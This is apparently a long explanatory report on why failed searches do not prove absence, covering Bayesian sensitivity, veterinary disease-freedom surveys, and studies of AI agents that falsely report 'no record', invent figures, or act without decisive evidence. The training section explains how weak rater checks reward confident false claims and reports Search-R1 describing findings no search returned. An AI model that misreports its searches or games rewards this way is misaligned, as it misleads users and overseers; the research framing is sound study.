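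In general, let *p* be the prior probability that the item exists and *r* the search sensitivity. A search can fail in two ways. The item exists and the search misses it, with probability *p*(1 − *r*), or the item doesn't exist, with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1 − *pr*. The probability that the item exists after a failed search is the first of them divided by the total:

*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

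With *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.9 this is 0.05/0.55, again about 9%. The formula is a special case of the one Hahn and colleagues use, with selectivity set to 1, which means it assumes that the search never finds an item that isn't there. That is reasonable if somebody checks the results and discards false hits, but checking the results can't correct misses.

| Prior probability that the item exists | After a failed search, *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 0.99 |
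|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 89% | 82% | 47% | 8% |

A search with a sensitivity of 0.1 barely changes any prior, and with a sensitivity of zero the formula returns *p* exactly. Even a very good search can leave substantial doubt. If a doctor was 90% sure that somebody had tested a common painkiller in pregnancy, a failed search with 90% sensitivity should leave her close to undecided between no such test existing and the search having missed it.

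The prior is usually harder to justify than the sensitivity. It should be high for a drug that doctors have prescribed for forty years and very low for a compound that chemists made last month, and two sensible people may disagree about most cases in between. They can still agree that a failed search multiplies the odds that the item exists by 1 − *r*. A failed search with 90% sensitivity therefore divides anyone's odds by ten, and an AI system that reported its sensitivity could leave the prior to the user.

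### Why repeated searches do not multiply

When one search misses half the trials, people naturally search again. Suppose three independent searches each find half of what an index holds, and the prior probability that a particular trial exists is 50%. If the index contains every trial, all three searches would miss an existing one with probability 1/8, so if they all find nothing, the probability that the trial exists falls to 11%.

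If the index covers only 70% of the literature, an existing trial has a 30% chance of not being in it. Even if the trial is indexed, all three searches miss it one time in eight. The overall miss rate is therefore about 39%, and three failed searches lower the probability that the trial exists only from 50% to 28%. More searches would hardly help, because even finding everything in the index would lower the probability only to 0.15/0.65, or 23%.

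| Independent searches, all finding nothing | Complete index | Index covering 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 39% |
| 3 | 11% | 28% |
| 5 | 3% | 24% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 23% |
| no limit | 0% | 23% |

Repeated searches of the smaller index are independent for trials in the index, but all of them miss any trial outside it. Each search finds 35% of the whole literature. Someone who used that accurate figure but treated ten searches as unrelated would multiply the odds by 0.65 ten times and get 1.3%, when the right answer is 23%.

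Searches of a complete index can all miss the same trial too. If half the trials use the drug's generic name and the other half only a brand name, a query might find 90% of the first half and 10% of the second, or 50% on average. Three such queries would all miss an existing trial about 36% of the time, compared with 12.5% if their failures were independent. After three failures, the probability that a trial exists would be 27% rather than 11%, because each failure makes it more likely that any existing trial uses only the brand name.

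Asking the same AI system the same question three times is close to this case. The replies may differ in wording, but the system probably consults the same index and tends to choose similar search terms. Tests of AI search agents have found failures of this kind as well as simpler ones. Standage's advice to look again in a different way is better, because a second index can lower the floor, which rewording the query cannot do. If the second index held half of what the first left out, the two together would cover 85% of the literature and the floor would drop from 23% to 13%.

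### Measuring search sensitivity

The most direct way to measure search sensitivity is to run the search on items known to exist and count the misses. If the search finds 30 out of 30, its miss rate is probably below 10%, because a search with a true miss rate of 10% would find all 30 only 0.9³⁰ of the time, or about 4%. The statistical rule of three generalizes this: after *n* successes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. Lowering the bound to 1% would therefore take about 300 items, all of them found. If the search found only 27 out of 30, the miss rate could plausibly be as high as 24%.

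The result applies only to items like the ones in the test. An engineer who plants thirty invented records in an index and finds them all has learned how well the system searches that index, but not how much of the literature the index covers. To measure both, she could take trials from an outside list, such as the records of several hospital ethics committees, and search for them without adding them to the index.

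Known items are also likely to be easier to find than unknown ones, since somebody has already found them. Famous trials are the worst choice for testing a language model, which may remember them from its training data and name them even if its search fails. A developer who wanted a high sensitivity figure could choose trials whose titles repeat the words of the question. The figure would be accurate for those trials but much too high for obscure ones.

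When there is no list of known items, two searches can sometimes measure each other. Ecologists use this method, capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry the mark. Suppose that one search finds 40 trials on a topic and another finds 30, with 24 in both:

1. The second search found 24 of the 40 trials that the first had found, so its sensitivity is about 60%.
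2. If 30 trials are 60% of the total, there are about 50.
3. The two searches together found 46 different trials, so about four are still missing.

The estimate assumes that trials found by the first search are neither more nor less likely than others to be found by the second. Literature searches tend to violate this assumption, because a trial in a well-known English-language journal is easy for both to find. The overlap is then too large and the estimated total too small. If there were another 20 trials in journals that neither search covered, the calculation would still give 50 when the true total was 70. The estimate is more reliable when the searches use different methods, such as querying a database and writing to researchers in the field.

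Capture-recapture has a worse problem with absence claims. If both searches return nothing, the estimate is zero times zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The result is the same whether there was nothing to find or both searches missed everything.

Sensitivity must therefore be estimated from similar questions with known answers. To judge a report that no trial has tested a particular drug in pregnancy, a developer could collect a few hundred other drugs for which such a trial exists, ask the system the same question about each, and count how often it finds one. Most of those drugs should have only one or two trials. A search that has a 60% chance of finding any given trial will find at least one of five about 99% of the time, so it would look nearly perfect in a test on well-studied drugs even though it would miss a lone trial 40% of the time.

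The developer should also test the complete procedure a user would get, with the same index, time limit and number of queries. The sensitivity measured with an hour of searching is a poor estimate of the sensitivity of a twenty-second search.

### Surveys for freedom from animal disease

Veterinary authorities have turned this reasoning into rules. A country that wants to export pigs may have to show that they are free of a disease, and it cannot test every pig. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH, formerly OIE) publishes the international standards in its *Terrestrial Animal Health Code*. The Code's surveillance chapter defines confidence as the probability that the surveillance would detect infection if the population were infected. It equates this with the sensitivity of the surveillance, which is the same quantity as *r*.

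Under this definition, confidence also depends on the assumed prevalence. Epidemiologists call this assumed figure the design prevalence, and it is the smallest share of infected animals that the survey sets out to detect. If 1% of a large population is infected and the test is perfect, *n* randomly chosen animals will all test negative with probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability falls below 5% at 299 animals, so a survey of that size gives 95% confidence.

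| Design prevalence | Animals needed for 95% confidence, perfect test | Test that detects 80% of infected animals |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 |

If all 299 animals test negative, the authority can reject the possibility that 1% or more are infected, with a known chance of error, but it has not shown that none are. A government that wanted an easy result could choose a design prevalence of 5% and test only 59 animals, so a reader who sees "95% confidence" without the design prevalence can't tell what level of infection the survey could detect.

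How the sample is spread also matters. OIE's *Animal health surveillance* (2022), an edition of the same chapter, requires surveys to allow for clustering, such as that of infected animals within a herd or infected farms within an area. Suppose that 2% of farms are infected and that half the animals on each of those farms carry the disease, so that 1% of all animals are infected. An inspector who tests about thirty animals on each of ten farms has tested as many as the table requires. But the chance that at least one of the ten farms is infected is only 18%, so the survey's confidence can't be higher than that. Testing more animals on the same ten farms wouldn't raise that limit, just as running more queries on the same index can't find documents it doesn't include.

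The probability that the country is free of disease depends on the prior as well as the survey, so 95% confidence doesn't mean a 95% probability of freedom. If the chance of infection at the design prevalence was 50% beforehand, a negative survey reduces it to about 5%. If it was 90%, because a neighbouring country had an outbreak and animals cross the border, it is still 31% afterwards.

Authorities don't always need a survey to declare a country free of a disease. WOAH lets a country count as historically free of African swine fever without surveillance for that specific virus if it meets general conditions and follows the import rules for pigs. This resembles Walton's premise, because the disease kills so many of the pigs it infects that farmers and vets would probably notice an outbreak, as long as they know what to look for and report what they see. For aquatic animals, WOAH has four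 pathways for declaring a country free of a disease, and asks the authority for evidence that it has met the requirements of the one it uses.

A design prevalence of 1% is easier to defend for a contagious disease than for research papers. An infection that reaches one pig is likely to spread, so it seldom stays at one in 100,000 for long. But a trial may remain the only one on its question for decades. Citations would make it easier to find, but other authors may never cite it.

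A searcher can still use the format and state how many items would have to exist for the search to probably find at least one. Suppose tests on similar questions show that a system finds each trial with 45% probability, independently of the others. It could then report that it would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one trial if five existed, and a 45% chance if only one did.

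## How AI systems come to report absences that are false

A customer asks a shop's support assistant about an order she placed a minute ago. The assistant is a language model that can query the shop's database. Its query returns an empty list, so it tells her that the shop has no record of her order. The order exists, but the assistant queried a copy of the database that is ninety seconds behind the original.

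The example comes from *No Results Is Not Absence*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co about agents, which are models that call search engines, databases and other tools. The post gives four causes of a misleading "not found", one of which is an out-of-date index. The agent may also have searched the wrong source, such as current support tickets when the customer's ticket is in an archive. It may have sent a badly formed query, such as "the thing" to a system that expects an order number. Or the record may be there, but the agent's account has no permission to see it.

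Each of these produces the same empty list as a record that doesn't exist, and the model tends to write the same sentence in all five cases. According to the post, this is because a negation is the most natural way to put an empty list into English. A search of the wrong archive has a sensitivity of zero, so finding nothing there is no evidence about the order. A customer who reads "We have no record of your order" can't tell that the wrong archive was searched.

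### Badly formed queries that look like empty results

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four nearly identical queries to a commercial database of people and their jobs.

| Seniority | Number of employees | Results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | not given | 160,884 |

The database uses the label "vp" for vice-presidents and requires a comma between the two ends of a range. All four replies included a success code. The second reply appears to show that companies of this size have no vice-presidents. In the third query, the hyphen made the server drop the size filter, so the count is the same as for companies of any size.

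Whether a bad query produces an error depends mostly on how the vendor documents the permitted values. If the vendor lists them in the schema, a machine-readable description of the interface, software can reject anything else. If the vendor only describes them in prose for human readers, no software enforces them. Li and colleagues sent altered queries to 27 vendors and set aside those that the servers interpreted correctly. Among the rest, all 111 queries that broke a schema rule produced an error, but 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose did not. Only 15.2% of the parameters in 2,501 public interface descriptions had a schema rule.

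Li and colleagues then gave twelve models ordinary search tasks. One task needed a value for a person's department, but the documentation gave only one of the eighteen accepted terms, "executive". In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term that the database doesn't use. To find information-security staff, for example, they tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the database lists these people under "it".

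In the full test, each model saw the real reply and could query again, for up to four turns, before answering the user. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with zero rows. The model tried a different value in only 11 of these, and none of those retries found anything. Another model classified the answers. In 41% of the 94 runs, the answer falsely claimed an absence, and in 28% it did so without hedging. In a further 12%, the model made up a figure, such as "5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies". The models did not claim absences when a query used accepted terms and real rows came back, so the empty replies seem to have caused the false claims.

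Most answers contained a hedge, but Li and colleagues point out that this only passes the problem to the user, who knows less about the search than the agent did. Putting the list of departments into the schema worked much better, reducing the failures from 88 out of 88 to none out of 89.

The 41% rate applies to one kind of trap, so it is a poor guide to everyday use. The same test with two other vendors produced no false empty results. One vendor used standard language codes, which every model used correctly. The other described a car's condition as "used or new", and models searching for certified pre-owned cars always chose "used", which returned plausible but wrong rows. Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with the company whose service relayed their queries.

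### Typed results

An obvious remedy is for the tool to return more than a bare list. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes that every piece of evidence an agent needs should carry one of four statuses:

- **Resolved:** the lookup returned a value.
- **Empty match:** the lookup worked and found nothing.
- **Lookup error:** the lookup failed.
- **Stale:** the value is too old to rely on.

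If any required item is unresolved, the agent must name what is missing and either withhold its conclusion or pass the decision to a person. An empty match can count as a real negative only if the people responsible for the agent have decided, based on a completeness statement they believe, that the source's coverage justifies it.

Song illustrates the rule with a program that allocates electrical power to two data centres. The demand is 600 kW, the second site has 400 kW to spare, and the first site's record is missing. A common programming shorthand turns the missing record into a zero, so the program reports a shortage of 200 kW that may not exist. A version that checks the record's status first reports insufficient evidence and names the site. When the first site has a recorded capacity of zero, both versions correctly report the shortage. The test shows that programmers can build the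 distinction between a missing record and a recorded zero into software. It did not involve a language model, so it does not show that a model would preserve the distinction when writing an answer.

The statuses also don't separate the five causes of an empty list very well, because most of them would count as an empty match.

| Why the list is empty | Likely status | What the tool would also have to report |
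|---|---|---|
| The item doesn't exist | empty match | that the source is complete |
| Wrong source | empty match | which collection and period it covers |
| Badly formed query | empty match, unless the software rejects it | the permitted terms |
| Index out of date | stale, if the tool knows its own delay | when the index was last updated |
| Access rules hide the record | empty match | that this account can't see everything |

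The "vice_president" query would pass as an empty match, since the server detected no error in the lookup. tianpan.co recommends that tools return most of the information in the last column and the query as the server ran it, which would have exposed the dropped size filter. The post also suggests a flag for records hidden by access rules. This needs some care, because a flag that appears only when a matching record is hidden reveals that the record exists. A standing notice that the account has limited access doesn't reveal this, but it is less informative.

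### When a search tool reports that it found nothing

Many search tools always return the closest few passages, however poor the match, so the model has to notice when none of them answers the question. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what happens if the tool reports failure instead. They used 557 factual questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, they removed the articles that contained the answer and any other passage that mentioned it. The tool then returned either its usual passages or a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information.

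The table shows how often six of the seven agents answered "unknown" to the 257 questions that came from Google users. In the last column, the tool returned its usual passages, but the model had standing instructions to answer "unknown" if the evidence was lacking.

| Agent | Usual passages | Message from the tool | Standing instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2% | 90.7% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4% | 99.6% | 33.5% |
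| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 34.2% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% | 2.7% | 21.4% |
| Search-R1 | 0.0% | 0.8% | not tested |

Across both sets of questions, the message raised the first three agents' average rate of "unknown" answers from 24.4% to 83.7% and lowered their wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. Haiku's rate of "unknown" answers doubled to 69.6% when the message also suggested trying a different query or answering "unknown". A low-confidence warning placed above the usual passages had almost no effect.

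Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory. With the message in place, they were right on 39% of the questions without seeing any supporting passage, and wrong on 35% to 47%, depending on the model and the set. Memory is often reliable for the sort of fact that appears in Wikipedia, but not for whether anyone has run an obscure trial, and a "no" from memory would be an absence claim with no search behind it. Chandradevan and colleagues counted answers of "unknown" to questions that do have answers, so their figures are not rates of false absence. The figures do show that a clear report of failure from a tool may not change what a capable model tells the user.

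A real tool would also have to detect which questions its index couldn't answer, whereas in the main experiment the researchers supplied this information. In the runs with Qwen3-8B, a simple statistical predictor using the search scores, with a setting meant to keep false alarms to about 5%, identified only 16% of the unanswerable Google questions and 37% of the others. A language model acting as judge identified 61% and 71%, but it also rejected the results for 28% and 36% of the questions that the index could answer. These errors are not surprising, since reporting that "nothing here answers the question" is itself an absence claim.

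### Searches that make the answer worse

A failed search can also cause a model to miss a question it could have answered without searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) took a fixed collection of documents for a set of hard browsing questions, removed every document that supported a correct answer, and left the irrelevant and misleading ones. Without tools, six models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When they could search the stripped collection, the average fell to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5 dropped the most, from 44.5% to 8.0%.

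These figures measure accuracy, and a wrong answer could be either a wrong name or a claim that nothing fits. But the same behavior could produce a false report of absence if a model remembered a trial, searched an index that lacked it, and dropped it from the answer. The six models behaved quite differently from Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, which kept to their memories. The questions were also different and much harder, so a developer would have to test whether a particular system favors its memory or its search results.

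The same researchers traced where the models' queries came from. More than half were based on something the model had come up with itself. After a failed search, the models often just rephrased the previous query, so five such failures may provide little more evidence of an absence than one.

When a search did return supporting evidence, the models often failed to use it. Evidence counted as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds, and this happened less than a third of the time for each of the four models reported. A model that ignores one document may still reach the same answer from another. Still, a whole system can have far lower sensitivity than its search engine. If the engine returned the only relevant trial 90% of the time and the model used it in a third of those cases, the system would find the trial 30% of the time.

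### Missing records and missing lines

An agent can rely on a false absence without stating it. If it refunds a charge after failing to load the refund history, it has in effect assumed that nobody has already refunded the charge.

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested this in simulated workplaces, with tasks such as issuing refunds and updating records. In 43 cases they made one decisive record unavailable, so that the agent could no longer establish that the action was justified. They tested three agents, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash. Removing the record reduced how often the agents acted by 37 to 45 percentage points, but they still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the cases. In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted, it had called the tool that should have supplied the record, so a failure to look explains very few of these actions.

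A warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect. Unexpectedly, it helped when the person making the request said that somebody had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. The agents then acted in only 6, 10 and 6 of the 43 cases, down from 23, 20 and 23. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents respond more to a claim that conflicts with the evidence than to a lack of evidence. One possible reason is that mentioning the record makes the gap easier to notice.

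An earlier experiment with text supports the same conclusion. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave fourteen models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed changes to computer code. The models did not have to look anything up, because they were given both versions, which together averaged only about 5,000 tokens (word fragments).

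The score was F1, which is high only if a model lists most of the missing lines and few that aren't missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average, 71.2, and no model scored above 40 on the code. Scores were much higher when Fu and colleagues inserted foreign lines instead of removing lines. The three models they tested this way scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86 on the code. They suspect that the models' attention mechanism, which relates each piece of text to other pieces, has no text to attend to where lines are missing. This explanation is supported by a further test, in which putting a placeholder in each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average.

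These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. But this job doesn't require a language model, because an ordinary file-comparison program finds every missing line instantly. An agent that has a complete list and a set of results to check against it should run such a program.

### Graders with three labels

Training can also cause false reports of absence if graders reward the wrong answers. Automatic fact-checkers often label each claim as supported by the evidence, refuted by it, or neither ("insufficient" or "not enough information").

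Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, used these labels to check encyclopedia articles that language models had written from memory. A grading model split each article into separate claims and compared them with Wikipedia's page on the same subject, or with selected websites. For gpt-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers, it found 68.4% of the claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% insufficient. If *n*ₛ claims are supported and *n*ᵣ refuted out of a total of *N*, two of the scores are:

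- true rate = *n*ₛ / *N*
- precision = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ᵣ)

A grader of this kind has trouble with the claim "No trial has tested this drug in pregnant women". The right label is "insufficient" if the claim is true but none of the grader's pages states this, and also if the claim is false but none of them mentions the trial. The grader therefore can't distinguish these two cases.

Saeed and Razniewski use the true rate and precision for measurement, and they report the unverifiable share separately. As training rewards, the two scores would have opposite effects. The true rate gives no credit for a correct absence claim that nobody has written down, so a model would do better to leave it out. Precision ignores insufficient claims, so a model could claim that any given thing does not exist and be penalized only when the grader's pages showed that it does.

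A grader can also misapply the label if it learned it from poor examples. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, point out that "not enough information" describes a claim together with a particular set of evidence. Dataset builders have to construct those sets, and the simplest way is to leave the evidence blank. A grader that Qiu and colleagues trained on blanks recognised other blanks perfectly. It failed on all 54 test cases where the evidence was on topic but didn't settle the claim, and it usually answered "supported". Training on harder examples helped, but the best single type raised the success rate only to about 69%.

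A grader with the same weakness would reward the model for claiming that no trial has included pregnant women, even if the only evidence offered was a passage about one large trial that excluded them.

### What a rater's reward teaches

Human raters who search for the item reported missing can also reward false reports of absence if their searches usually fail. The numbers in the following example are invented.

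A model has searched for a trial and found nothing, but there is still a 40% chance that one exists. A careful answer that states where the model looked receives a reward of 0.7. The answer "No such trial exists" receives 1, or 0 if the rater finds the trial. When a trial exists, the rater finds it one time in five. The chance that the rater finds a trial is therefore 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the expected reward for the confident answer is 0.92. Training on these rewards would teach the model to give the confident answer, even though it is false 40% of the time.

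A rater who always found an existing trial would reverse the preference, because the confident claim would then earn only 0.6. Otherwise the developer has to make being caught cost something. If the model loses *L* points when the rater finds the trial, the confident claim earns 0.92 − 0.08*L*, which is less than 0.7 only if *L* is greater than 2.75. In general, let *p* be the probability that the item exists after the failed search, *d* the probability that the rater finds it if it does, and *s* the reward for the careful answer. The careful answer pays better when:

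*L* > (1 − *s*) / (*pd*) − 1

| Chance that the rater finds an existing trial | Expected reward for "none exists", no penalty | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.98 | more than 14 |
| 20% | 0.92 | more than 2.75 |
| 50% | 0.80 | more than 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.70 | anything above 0 |
| 100% | 0.60 | none |

A penalty just above 2.75 would stop the model from making the flat claim when the chance that a trial exists is 40% or more, but not when it is 35%. Restricting the claim to cases where that chance is below 5% would take a penalty of 29. No penalty works if raters never find the trials that exist, and to set one the developer has to know roughly how often they do, which will differ between a famous drug and an obscure one.

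Search-R1, one of the agents that Chandradevan and colleagues tested, was trained with a reward only for matching the correct answer exactly, so "unknown" was never rewarded but a guess could be. When the search tool reported that it had found nothing, Search-R1 searched more, answered "unknown" less than 1% of the time, and was wrong in about 94% of cases. In 72% of those wrong runs, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. The comparison with the other agents isn't controlled, because they differ in much more than their rewards, but Search-R1's behaviour is what we would expect from a reward that favours guessing over "unknown".

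A rater's chance of catching a false absence may be lower than 20%. A rater who uses the same search engine as the model will tend to miss the same trials, and the claims that most need checking are those where that engine has already failed. If that lowers the chance to 5%, the necessary penalty rises from 2.75 to 14. A rater who searched a different index would have a better chance, but each check would cost much more.

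## Stating exactly what was searched

To check the answer "No trial has tested this drug in pregnant women", a rater has to look everywhere a trial might be. Suppose the AI system instead answers, "On 1 March 2026, I searched the abstracts in register R for the drug's generic name and the word 'pregnant', and no records matched." The rater can then repeat the search and compare the results in about a minute.

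The longer answer declares its scope by naming a collection, a date and a matching rule. Without the date, a record that the register added on 2 March would make a correct answer look wrong. The rater needs the matching rule to know that the search would have missed an abstract about "expectant mothers". Declaring the scope only partly certifies the absence, because the user asked about trials and the answer is about records in one register.

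Even a claim about one register can mean several things. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three claims about missing records. The paper covers the records that automated systems leave for actions such as disabling an account, but the distinction also works for trials.

| Claim | What it takes to support it |
|---|---|
| The search returned no matching record | the search results |
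| The register held no matching record on 1 March | reason to believe that the search reached every record that could match |
| The register had never held a matching record by 1 March | a history that includes deleted records |

A rater who repeats the search confirms only the claim in the top row. If the search tool omits records without an abstract, her results will omit them too. If she repeats the search in June, she needs to know which records are new, or she will be checking a different collection.

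### Closed and open worlds

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) names two ways to treat a fact that a database doesn't contain. Under the closed-world assumption, a simple fact is false if it doesn't follow from the database. Under the open-world assumption, a fact remains unknown if neither it nor its negation follows from the database.

An airline's timetable suits the closed-world assumption because if it lists no flight from Vancouver to Porto, the airline doesn't sell one. A traveller's list of flights she has taken needs the open-world assumption, at least for questions about which flights exist. The two tables could have the same columns and rows. Imielinski (1999), in a review of Reiter's paper, calls the two readings equally reasonable. In practice, the choice depends on who keeps the table and why.

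The closed-world assumption can also contradict the database it is meant to interpret. Suppose a record states that investigators tested a drug at hospital A or hospital B, but not which. The record doesn't prove that they tested it at A, so the assumption treats that as false. It treats testing at B as false for the same reason, and together these two conclusions contradict the record. Reiter showed that this can't happen in Horn databases, which exclude either-or facts of this kind.

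Few sources are complete about everything. A hospital's records may include every admission but only the allergies that patients mentioned. *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020) describes the local closed-world assumption, which treats a database as closed for some kinds of fact and open for the rest. Completeness statements specify which kinds are closed. The hospital could state that its list of admissions since 2010 is complete and make no such promise about allergies. If nobody has made a statement, researchers sometimes estimate completeness from statistical patterns or extract it from text, two of the methods that the survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) covers. Such an estimate can make an absence more or less probable, but it can't prove the absence.

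A user who reads "I found no trials" and concludes that there are none is making the closed-world assumption that whatever the system searched lists every trial. If the system states what it searched, she can at least ask whether that assumption is sensible.

### The source's scope and the question's scope

A source justifies the answer "no" only if it is complete for its own scope and that scope contains the scope of the question. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, write the second condition as *S*(*q*) ⊆ *S*(*E*), where *S* is scope, *q* is the question and *E* is the evidence. Their example asks whether any paper in any track of an invented conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. In each version, the reader sees the same list of titles, none of which contains the phrase, but the list comes from a different source.

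| Source of the titles | Complete for its own scope? | Scope contains the question's? | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search of all tracks | no | yes | unknown |
| Official index of the main track | yes | no | unknown |
| Official index of the whole conference | yes | yes | no |

A complete source can still have the wrong scope. A register that is complete up to 2024 doesn't cover 2025, one country's register doesn't cover the world, and a list of every trial in healthy volunteers doesn't cover trials in patients. A source may also list every item but omit the attribute that the question is about, which is easier to overlook. A complete index of trial titles can show whether any title contains the word "pregnant", but not whether any trial enrolled pregnant women, since some trials that did won't have the word in their titles. The matching rule is therefore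 part of the scope.

The rule never allows a plain "no" to "Has anyone ever tested this?", because no source covers every trial that anyone has run. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) sets a similar limit for software that checks the work of AI agents, where evidence from a record can neither satisfy nor refute a requirement about the world. That limit is sensible if the checker must give a definite verdict. But a user who only wants to know how likely it is that a trial exists should still treat a failed search as evidence against one, and give it more weight the more sensitive the search was.

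### Does the library have that function?

"Version 2.3 of this library exports no function named `merge_intervals`" is about as good as an absence claim gets. A program can load the library, list every name it makes available to users and compare each one with `merge_intervals`. The list comes from the library itself, so the reader doesn't have to trust a separate index. There are still some complications:

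- **Dynamic attributes.** In Python and some other languages, a library can create a function at the moment somebody asks for it by name. Such a function works but needn't appear in the list, so the program should also request the name directly.
- **Generated code.** Some libraries build their functions from a data file during installation or loading. A search of the source files would find no definition. The list should come from the running library, with the same optional components as the user has.
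- **Later versions.** Python's text strings had no method named `removeprefix` in version 3.8, and version 3.9 added one. The claim about 3.8 will always be true. "Python has no method for that" was true until October 2020, and a language model that learned mostly from older code may still repeat it.

The user wants to merge some overlapping intervals, though, and probably doesn't care what the function is called. It might be called `union`, `coalesce` or `flatten`, or it might be an option of a function whose name suggests something else. The list of names doesn't include what each function does, and Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can always decide from a program's code whether the program computes a given kind of result.

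| Claim about version 2.3 | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| No function is named `merge_intervals` | the full list of names |
| No function's documentation contains "interval" | the full text of the documentation |
| No single function merges overlapping intervals | a correct judgement about every function |
| Nobody could merge intervals using this library | no list, because functions can be combined |

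A programmer or a language model could read the documentation for all 300 functions in a library and judge each one. That is far better evidence than a search for one name, but a single wrong judgement can make the conclusion false. If an assistant checks only the name and then tells the user that the library can't merge intervals, it has confused the first row of the table with the third. A user who finds `coalesce` can refute the assistant's claim by running the function on two overlapping intervals.

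### Checking the whole record of an agent's run

Developers who check AI agents face the same problem when they ask whether an agent did *not* do something. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a system that grades an agent's work using a record of its messages and tool calls. To establish that the agent never used a particular tool, SAURON compares the tool's name with every recorded call. A search that returns no matches doesn't establish an absence from material that nobody examined, and neither does a view of the record shortened to save space.

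Even the full check proves only that this tool is missing from the record. Sanayei and colleagues instruct their grading model not to infer from this that the agent avoided a whole category of behaviour, such as wasting resources, because the agent might have wasted them by other means. Similarly, the absence of a function with a given name does not show that no other function does the same job.

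Checking everything costs money. Sanayei and colleagues explain that ruling out a kind of error can mean examining the entire record. In one of their tests, graders had to decide whether 148 recorded runs were free of each of 21 kinds of error. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, SAURON was more accurate than its two competitors but cost $841, about twice as much as either. On a different set of tasks, where it could often fetch just the records it needed, it cost 23% less than one of those competitors.

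A checker has to divide up a record that is too long to read at once. In *Beyond Corrected Memory*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider duties such as cancelling an order after somebody withdraws approval for it. A language model reviews the record page by page for a valid cancellation. The software accepts that there was none only if the pages cover the whole record, every page has a completed review that found nothing, and the record includes the deadline. In their worked example, changing the number of completed pages from one to zero changes the verdict from "violation" to "undetermined".

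This prevents the model from skipping a page but not from misreading one. If the model overlooks a cancellation 5% of the time, and the record contains only one, on a single page, the procedure misses it 5% of the time, however many pages there are. False alarms, however, become more likely with more pages. If the model wrongly reports a cancellation on 2% of pages, then a record of 50 pages with no cancellation has a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm, which would block a correct finding of absence. Somebody therefore has to check the reported matches, which is easier than checking the pages without any.

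Reading every page also can't reveal what the system never recorded. Yu and colleagues studied 398 pairs of runs in which one run fulfilled a duty and the other violated it. They removed one kind of evidence from both records, such as whether a message had reached its recipient. In 328 of the pairs, the two records became identical, and too incomplete for any reader to tell which agent had done its duty.

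### CROWN-QA

Min and colleagues built a benchmark, CROWN-QA, to test whether language models can tell when an item's absence from a source justifies answering "no". Its main part is 2,500 pairs of artificial cases about academic records, grant eligibility, medical contraindications, legal rules and conference proceedings. Both cases in a pair have the same question and list the same facts, which never include the one asked about, but they describe the source differently. The right answer is "no" in the case where the source covers the question and "unknown" in the other. In half of the pairs, the source in the "unknown" case is partial, and in the other half it is complete for the wrong scope.

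A model that always answered "no" or always answered "unknown" would get half the cases right. Min and colleagues therefore count two kinds of error separately. Over-closure is answering "no" when the evidence doesn't cover the question, and under-closure is answering "unknown" when it does. The table gives both rates for three models, with over-closure first.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
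|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.2% / 21.6% | 40.8% / 11.8% | 76.0% / 0.9% |
| States the rule | 26.9% / 13.2% | 13.3% / 19.6% | 44.6% / 5.4% |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 27.9% / 4.4% | 12.4% / 7.8% | 24.8% / 4.9% |
| Rule, with "unknown" if uncertain | 13.0% / 30.6% | 12.1% / 21.7% | 31.0% / 6.8% |
| Rule, with a second look at the answer | 8.8% / 42.3% | 16.6% / 13.1% | 51.8% / 2.0% |

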